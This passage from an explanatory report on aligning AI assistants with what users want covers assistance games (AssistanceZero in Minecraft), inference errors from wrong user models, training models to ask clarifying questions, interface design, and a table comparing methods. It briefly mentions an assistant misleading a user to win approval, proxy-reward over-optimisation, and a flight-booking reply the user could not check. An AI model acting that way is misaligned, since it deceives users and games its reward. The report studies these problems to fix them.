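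where the sum runs over all steps and γ is the discount factor. Training looks for the assistant policy that makes J as large as possible for a given human policy.

If π_H behaved exactly like real users and the reward counted their effort, J would equal the user objective V except for the discount. The assistant would ask a question whenever the answer was worth the user's time, even without a separate reward for asking. It would also gain nothing by misleading the user, because its reward depends on her goal rather than her opinion of the assistant.

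Until recently, researchers had solved such games only for toy problems with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger game in Minecraft, where the assistant has to help a human build a house without seeing the human's plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

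With standard reinforcement learning, most of the assistant's early attempts were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. One part of its network predicts which block belongs at each position, another predicts what the human will do next, and a search algorithm uses both predictions to choose an action. With a simulated human, it built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158.

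Laidlaw and colleagues then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant fine-tuned to imitate such a helper. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. It also learned from corrections, so when a participant removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed others.

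The assistant trained by imitation was a weak baseline because it learned from only nine recorded sessions of human help. The study also did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Minecraft, unlike in a writing task, a complete plan exists before the work begins, and a program can check every block against it.

### When the model of the user is wrong

J equals V only if the human policy π_H is realistic. An assistant infers the user's goal from her actions by assuming she follows π_H. If she doesn't, it will infer the wrong goal, and the gap returns.

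Suppose an assistant initially thinks a user is equally likely to want long or short articles. It writes 900 words, and she doesn't comment on the length. Under its model of users, someone who wanted a short article would complain 90% of the time, so it concludes that she is 91% likely to want long ones. If real users complain only 40% of the time, the right figure is 63%. If she says nothing about length a second time, the assistant becomes 99% sure when it should be 74% sure. Better planning would not help, because the plan would start from the same mistaken belief.

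In the Minecraft experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of the human player, and the choice of model affected how well the assistants performed. After five minutes, real people had finished 42% of the house, while models trained only to maximise the reward had finished 96% or 97%. Assistants trained with those models did worst. Models trained only by imitation were too slow, and the best-fitting one had finished 17%. A model that combined imitation with planning had finished 44%, and assistants trained with such combinations generally did best.

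Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying assistance games to language models by using one model to play a user with a written task and another to judge whether the task got done. This resembles CollabLLM's set-up and would have the same problems with simulated users and judges. Fine-tuning the simulator on real users' messages, as Suh and colleagues did, should help, but those messages don't show what people wanted but never said.

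### Training a model to ask

A narrower version of the idea teaches a model only when to ask and what to ask about. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from complete requests made by users of a commercial assistant. In some requests they obscured the goal, such as by changing "summarize this article" to "work on this article", and in others they also removed details. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in fewer than 11% of these cases.

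To train a model to ask questions, the researchers first mapped out possible conversations. At each point, a stronger model that knew the missing information proposed several questions, and a simulated user answered them. Each question received a reward for the information it obtained immediately, plus the average value of the conversations that followed. Training made the better questions at each point more likely. Because the conversations were mapped in advance, the training itself needed no simulated user.

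| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the goal is obscured | Asks when details are missing too | Asks when the request is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained on the map | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask clarifying questions more often, but almost regardless of whether it needed to. Training taught it to tell when it needed to ask. This ability transferred only partly to a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, where the trained model asked for clarification on about 16% of them, up from 1%.

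Zhang and colleagues also report that the trained model's answers covered the user's needs better. On a scale from 0 to 1, coverage rose from 0.49 to 0.64 when the goal was obscured. It rose about as much, from 0.58 to 0.74, when the request was complete and there was almost nothing to ask about, so part of the gain must come from something other than the questions.

The test also counts asking a question as correct whenever information is missing, even if that information matters little or the user needs a long time to answer. The simulated user always cooperated, and Zhang and colleagues say their gains are probably an upper limit.

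### Helping users specify, steer and check

Changing the interface can narrow the gap without any training. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, distinguish three things that an interface can help a user do:

- Specify the task. Asked to write a to-do app, an assistant first replies that it will write a basic one in JavaScript with buttons to add and delete items, so the user can correct it.
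- Steer the process. The assistant shows an outline of the program in plain language, and editing the outline changes the program. Terry and colleagues call this a *surrogate process*, a simplified stand-in for what the system really does.
- Check the result. The assistant runs the program in a protected environment and adds comments that explain it.

For the newsletter, the assistant might show a one-line plan such as "900 words, for patients, motivational" above a button that starts the draft. In the first example, drafting at once was worth 0.8 on average and asking a question was worth 0.9. Suppose reading the plan lowers the value by 0.03 for every user, and four fifths of the users whose plan is wrong correct it. Then 92% get the right draft the first time, and the average value is 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.93. The plan does better than a question here because a satisfied user only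 has to glance at it. If users corrected only half of the mistakes, the value would be 0.87, and asking would be better.

Helping users check replies can also improve the feedback that developers train on. If the flight-booking assistant had been required to display the airline's own confirmation, the woman would have seen that there was none before she rated the reply. This would not have helped with the later cancellation.

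There is less evidence for interface changes than for most of the other methods. Terry and colleagues support their framework with examples of commercial and research systems for making images and writing code, not with a controlled comparison. Interface changes also give the user more to read and more controls to learn. An outline can also mislead her if the model doesn't follow it, because she will think she has fixed something she hasn't.

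### The methods compared

The methods are hard to rank because each study used its own tasks, models and measure of success. They can often be combined. For example, Coste and colleagues used an ensemble with a KL penalty.

| Method | Link repaired | Tested with people? | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, early stopping | Reward to model | Only as part of larger systems | Gives up some improvement |
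| Reward-model ensemble | Feedback to reward | No | More reward models to run; shared errors remain |
| Chi-squared penalty | Reward to model | No | Needs an estimate of the proxy's correlation with the true reward |
| Adversarial reward | Feedback to reward | Yes, 12 musicians | Unstable training; favours imitation of existing work |
| Fresh replies during training | Feedback to reward | No, models judged the results | Constant sampling and judging |
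| Hindsight feedback | Goal to feedback | Yes, 200 shoppers | Needs a simulation of consequences |
| Rewards for whole conversations | Feedback to reward | Yes, 201 writers | Computation; errors in the simulated user |
| Simulators trained on real users | Feedback to reward | Yes, 283 writers | Needs many real conversations |
| Assistance game | Goal to request | Yes, 16 Minecraft players | Needs a realistic model of the user and a reward that a program can calculate |
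| Training to ask questions | Goal to request | No | Some unnecessary questions |
| Interface changes | Goal to request, goal to feedback | Examples only | More for the user to read and learn |
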